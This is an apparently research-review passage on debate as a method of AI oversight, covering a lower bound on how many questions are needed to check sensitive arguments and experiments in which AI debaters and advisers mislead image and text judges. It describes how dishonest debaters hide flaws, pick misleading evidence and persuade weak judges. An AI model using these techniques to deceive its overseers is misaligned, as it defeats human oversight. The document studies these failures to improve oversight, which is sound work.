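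In a tree with several levels, the attention on a subclaim is the sum of the attention on the questions below it. At the top split, some sensitive block receives at most 1/ρ of the total. By the same argument, each subclaim in that block has a sensitive block one level down that receives at most 1/ρ of the attention on that subclaim. Repeating this down to the bottom gives a set H of questions that receives at most ρ^(−d) of all the attention. Reversing the answers to the questions in H reverses each chosen subclaim above them, and so reverses the main claim.

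The checker's attention to a question is the probability of asking it when the answers come from Y. These probabilities add up to at most m, so the checker asks something in H with probability at most m · ρ^(−d). Let N agree with Y except on H, and let Alice use the same strategy in both cases. The two conversations are identical until the checker asks a question in H, so the verdicts can differ only if it does.

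A checker who is right with probability at least 2/3 in both cases must therefore ask at least ρ^d/3 questions. For the three-level argument that needs all 99 subclaims at every split, this is 323,433 questions. The protocol needs about 1.1 · ρ^d debates to reach the same confidence, which is within a factor of about 3.3 of the minimum. The bound applies to each such tree separately, so a different protocol could not save much even on a favourable example.

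The earlier ledger result is a special case. The claim "every entry is 0" is an argument with one level, 1,048,576 parts and a sensitivity of 1,048,576, so the theorem again gives 349,526 questions. An honest opponent who has to look through the ledger does not reduce this number.

The theorem assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different. If all 99 parts of an AND rest on the same question, one answer settles them all. Real arguments often use the same evidence several times, which can make them easier to check than the bound suggests. The theorem also assumes that every split is at least ρ-sensitive, but the same proofs work with a different sensitivity at each level. For example, an argument with one split that needs all 99 parts, followed by two levels of two-thirds majorities, needs on the order of 99 · 4 · 4 = 1,584 debates.

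The most important assumption is that people's judgement is a black box, N, which the checker can learn about only by asking questions. N can be any black box, including one that describes people who answer exactly as before except on one obscure question out of a million, where they reverse their opinion for no reason. A checker who knew enough about people to rule out such cases might need fewer questions, and the theorem would not apply.

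### Finding a flaw and checking it

A judge in the debates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues can check the same argument by reading very little. If one of the 970,299 bottom-level answers is false, an all-knowing Bob points to it and the judge needs only 21 reads, compared with the 323,433 questions that Li and colleagues require. The numbers differ because debate query complexity counts only what the judge reads, and Bob already knows where the flaw is. In the new theorem, Bob has to find the flaw by asking questions, and the count includes his questions as well as the judge's.

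Irving and colleagues also left out the work of finding flaws in their theorem about PSPACE, since they assumed optimal play, in which a debater always knows which of the opponent's claims is false. Checking a flaw that somebody has pointed out may take one question, while finding it may take almost a million. The size of this gap depends on the argument. If Alice says that a conclusion fails because one of its 99 necessary parts is false, and names that part, the only sensitive block contains just that part, so the sensitivity is 1 and Bob always inspects the right place. If she says that all 99 parts hold, the sensitivity is 99.

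The lower bound limits how much of Alice's argument Bob can skip when he does not already know where the flaw is. It doesn't show that people have to answer many questions, so it leaves open whether a logarithmic number of reads is still enough for debaters with limited computing power. Doubly-efficient debate still needs only one human answer if Alice writes out the whole argument and Bob goes through it predicting every answer.

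Doubly-efficient debate therefore saves human answers, while the new protocol saves the debaters work. For the argument with two-thirds majorities, doubly-efficient debate uses one human answer, but the debaters must work through 970,299 bottom-level subclaims. With the new protocol, people give 293 answers to catch a lie with 99% probability, and Alice answers at most 87,021 subclaims in total. Each added level increases the saving in debaters' work, because it multiplies the size of the full argument by 99 and the number of debates by only 4.

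### Ways round the limit

Li and colleagues suggest two ways a better protocol might escape the bound. In one, Bob would use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on what she can compute. In their protocol he does not use this ability, and samples subclaims even when he could recognise the false one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an earlier idea of this kind, in which Bob tests Alice on similar problems whose answers he has planted, but this does not work for every type of problem.

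*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the older protocol, and Beth Barnes replied with a related hope that a judge might learn to separate arguments whose flaws the debaters would easily find from arguments whose flaws they would not. For example, mathematicians who understand a primality test can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma about it is correct, so if they find no error in the proof, that is some evidence that the proof is sound. By contrast, nobody can quickly tell which range contains a factor of a large number. A judge who could tell these cases apart could trust some long and sensitive arguments, but Barnes had no protocol for doing so.

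Such a protocol would need a Bob who knows roughly what Alice knows. Irving wrote in the same discussion that Alice should be unable to hide things from a similar model that can inspect her thoughts or her context. A stronger or very different Alice might steer through an argument in ways Bob cannot follow. The sampling protocol does not require Alice and Bob to be similar, as long as Bob can analyse the combining rule.

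The other way to avoid the bound is to stop treating human judgement as a black box. The proof that IP = PSPACE depends on looking inside the computation, but Li and colleagues consider this implausible for human judgement, because someone would have to be able to read the code that implements it. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about people would help. The polynomial black boxes in *How to Avoid Debate* are not subject to the bound, but they do not fit human judgement.

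### Arguments that need every step

Li and colleagues argue that their ban on sensitive arguments is natural when each step depends on imprecise human judgement. If people judge each of 99 steps correctly with probability 99%, and their mistakes are independent, they judge all 99 correctly only 37% of the time. An argument that needs every step is therefore weak evidence even if nobody lies. By contrast, if 66 of 99 papers are favourable and people make mistakes at the same rate, the chance that they misjudge 17 of the 66 is less than one in a trillion.

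This defence does not work for mathematical proofs, because the conclusion depends on every step, even when each step is practically certain. If a proof has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 smaller ones, Bob would need about 4.6 million debates to find a single false step with 99% probability, so checking all one million steps would be quicker. The protocol rejects such a proof if its sensitivity exceeds the limit, even if the proof is correct and Alice understands every line. She then has to find a less sensitive argument for the same theorem, which may not exist.

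Commenting in 2025 on an earlier, stricter definition of stability, Barnes said that any argument in which errors can accumulate was "out", including a proof that needs all its steps. Under the new definition, debate can check a proof with a few dozen steps but not a long one. Barnes and Christiano had expected such a limit in 2020, when they wrote that judges could trust only arguments whose flaws a random search would find. They added that many important decisions have no argument small or robust enough, and that mathematicians have sometimes believed false proofs for years.

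Lean can check a formal proof in full, so nobody needs to sample its steps. Rewriting the proof as a PCP would also make the argument insensitive, but Alice must be able to answer every subclaim. Irving pointed out that without this requirement, one could always create plenty of independent evidence by turning the question into polynomials over a finite field. An AI system with limited computing power may be unable to evaluate those polynomials, even if it knows the answer to the original question.

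The remaining hard cases are informal conclusions that one mistake can overturn, such as the claim that a large program has no serious bug. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a coding agent should supply many tests, so that the evidence holds up even if Bob doubts any one of them. The argument is then more stable but supports a weaker conclusion, because the tests can all miss a rare bug.

Nobody knows how many true conclusions have stable arguments. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her physics experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She said this may be impossible in some cases, such as when a model has learnt to translate without parallel texts. Jacob Pfau proposed testing the question with disputes about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof, so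 they would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

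## Experiments with judges who see few pixels or check few statements, 2018 to 2026

The theorems about debate mostly describe debaters who play perfectly. In 2018, Irving and colleagues approximated perfect play in an experiment with a game simple enough for a computer to search. Two players see a handwritten digit from MNIST and take turns revealing pixels to a judge, with one defending the right digit and the other a wrong one. The judge is a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels, and it sees only four or six of the image's 784 pixels. The players cannot lie about a pixel's value, but the one defending the wrong digit can choose misleading pixels.

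| Pixels seen | Accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to an answer helped more than two extra pixels did. Without a commitment, the liar wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit, so the honest player's two or three pixels have to help rule out all nine at once. When the liar commits, the judge compares only the two named digits, so the honest player can choose pixels that tell them apart. Irving and colleagues tested this version by playing each image against all nine possible lies and counting a win for the liar if any succeeded.

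The players were nearly optimal because they tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge's network while doing so. The judge was less well prepared because it treated the pixels as a random sample, although two opponents had picked them. The rules also hurt the honest player, since players could reveal only nonzero pixels. A liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8 because the honest player could not show that part of the 8 was missing.

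This experiment can't show whether the number of looks grows with log n, because every image was the same size. Testing that would require enlarging the images and measuring how many more pixels the judge needs for the same accuracy. Guan and colleagues varied the size of the task in their rewinding experiment, but they used a single prover and a robust claim, for which theory predicts no growth. The players also could not make claims about hidden pixels, and the debates in the theorems rely on such claims to keep the number of looks small.

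Irving and colleagues allowed claims about unrevealed pixels in an informal game in which people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel. A debater who said that a spot was green did not need to reveal it, because an opponent who knew this was false could win by revealing it. They found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but published no figures.

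### Comparing image debates with a single adviser

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it did not show whether the opponent mattered or whether any skilled player could have picked better pixels. A later experiment added a single adviser who names an answer and chooses all the evidence for it. The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. They measured how often the adviser or the first debater gave the right answer, since users would rely on this answer after training.

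The opponent helped when the judge had learned from random cells. On MNIST, the strongest adviser was right 90.4% of the time and the first debater 95.3%. On a version of MNIST altered so that all ten digits have the same average image, the adviser was right 72.0% of the time and the debater 93.3%. The adviser had found rare combinations of cells that fooled the judge, and an opponent prevented this.

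However, most of this accuracy was available without any players. Averaging the judge's output over all 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36 gave the right answer for 93.5% of the original images and 94.7% of the altered ones. Across six sets of images, debate between equally strong players never beat this averaging by more than 2.9 percentage points.

Debate's advantage over the adviser also disappeared once the judge had learned from the cells that players choose and could see the first player's answer. Both methods then reached about 94% on MNIST when each debater revealed two cells at once, while debates with four alternating turns reached only 88% to 89%. The opponent thus seems to have protected an unprepared judge from manipulation, but the experiment gives no sign of the larger benefit that complexity theory predicts.

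In the tests with the unprepared judge, the debaters searched the complete game, so their play did not cause the poor results. Four cells were also enough, since the judge could identify 99.2% of the MNIST images if a helper who recognised the digit picked the best four. But these players, like those of 2018, could not argue about the cells they left hidden. In a follow-up on two other sets of images, each player could attach one extra bit to every cell, a minimal form of argument much shorter than those the theorems rely on. The players used the bits mostly to repeat the first player's answer, and accuracy barely changed.

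### Judges who see only quotations

In debates about a text, a quotation can serve the same purpose as a revealed pixel. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019) describes a judge model, trained on short passages, that answered exam questions about passages three times as long, at about 30 sentences each. The judge was right 40.2% of the time without the passage, 44.1% with the whole passage and 44.7% with randomly chosen sentences. When another program chose the sentences, accuracy rose to 50.2%. This judge handled long texts poorly, so a few well-chosen sentences helped it more than the whole passage did.

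*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with people in every role. Most of the debaters had competitive debating experience. They argued about science fiction stories that the judge had not read, and software marked their word-for-word quotations as genuine. The judge could ask for more rounds in exchange for a small deduction in points. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

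Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with one adviser. They also needed less evidence in debates, where the debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average (about 970 characters), compared with 5.8% (about 1,600) for the adviser. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim is more believable when an opponent had the chance to refute it and did not, which is the same inference the judge in the theorems relies on.

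The judges and debaters were still well short of optimal. In 46% of the about two dozen wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument. In a quarter, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Some judges erred because they used too little of the budget, and they might have done better if they had read slightly more.

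When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer made judges more accurate than a single adviser did (78% compared with 80%). GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and often repeated itself.

A few months later, stronger models did show an advantage. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to write 16 versions of each argument and pick the most persuasive. Software again checked the quotations.

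| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then varied what a model judge could see. Compared with seeing both arguments and quotations, the judge was less accurate when it saw only the arguments and much more accurate when it saw only the quotations. The dishonest debater's arguments evidently reduced accuracy more than the honest debater's arguments improved it. In the theorems, claims can only help the judge, because an honest opponent exposes every false claim and the judge understands the rebuttal.

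Longer debates didn't help either. In tests of up to six rounds, model judges did best after one or two, and the weaker ones became less accurate as the debate went on. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. These tests come close to varying how much evidence the judge can inspect, but each extra round also adds argument.

Khan and colleagues describe their debaters as "far from optimal". When people chose the wrong answer, it was most often because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotations. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers were more persuasive. Training may improve results somewhat further. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debaters who practised against themselves on the same kind of question raised judge accuracy by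 about 4%.

The debaters could look up any sentence in the story, so these experiments were less demanding for them than the physics puzzles that exposed obfuscated arguments. The experiments show that a reader can often reach the right answer from a small part of a text, but because the stories were of broadly similar length, it remains unclear how much larger that part would have to be if the text were a hundred times longer.

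### Debates without a budget of checks

Khan and colleagues warned that without verified quotations, a liar could invent a different story. Two later experiments still found that debate helped people who read about real scientific questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 judgements about little-known topics such as mirror life. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. For claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with an adviser. Neither experiment varied how many facts the judges could check.

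Debate has had mixed results with model judges that can read the whole problem. In one test by Carro and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but that of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues report in their review that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found no consistent gain over letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that debate beats a single adviser on code, logic and maths once the judge is capable enough. These judges are limited by how well they reason, so the tests provide little evidence about how many facts a judge needs to inspect.

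### When a few checks do harm

A 2026 experiment varied the number of checks directly. It used questions about three imaginary continents, each described in about a page. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, were given the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and was given only the debate. The judge could then query another copy of the larger model to check whether the description supported particular statements. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

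| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 91.2% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 90.6% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| 20 | 100% | not tested |

Both judges did best with no checks, except that the larger judge had a perfect score with 20. The larger judge's wrong verdicts rose from 6 in 318 debates with no checks to 28 with one check, too large a difference to put down to chance. For the smaller judge, the change from no checks to one could easily be chance. The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. A judge who was right 98.1% of the time, as the larger judge was with no checks, would get 39 in a row right about half the time, so this result doesn't show that 20 checks are better than none.

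The experimenter looked at debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but wrongly with them. For the larger judge, about 60% of these errors began with a wrong or misleading answer from the checking model. For example, one query from the judge was whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description recorded the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it. The checking model should have returned "not addressed", but it returned "no", which made an honest debater appear to be lying.

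Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse how such mistakes add up when a person checks the claims of a single AI model. In their protocol, the person rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. Suppose the claim is that a conference schedule meets ten requirements, and each check tests one of them at random. If the person never makes mistakes, 29 checks keep the chance of accepting a schedule with one conflict below 5%. But if the person gets 1% of checks wrong, a faultless schedule may pass all 29 only 75% of the time. For it to pass 95% of the time, the person could get only about one check in 570 wrong. If people make more mistakes than this, there may be no number of checks that keeps both the risk of accepting a flawed schedule and the risk of rejecting a faultless one low. The paper's simulations used only AI models, so it does not measure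 how often people make such mistakes.

The smaller Llama judge had a different weakness. In about 80% of its new errors, it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took the confirmation as a sign that the debater was right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that people who researched an AI system's answers online also became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

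In the debates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, the opponent chooses what the judge checks, and the rules fix in advance how each result affects the verdict. The Llama experiment left both decisions to the judge. Its debaters were also far from optimal, since the liar had no training in deception and lost 98% of the debates in which the judge could check nothing. A closer test of the theorems would use a stronger liar, let the honest debater choose the check, and repeat the debates with descriptions that are one, ten and a hundred pages long.
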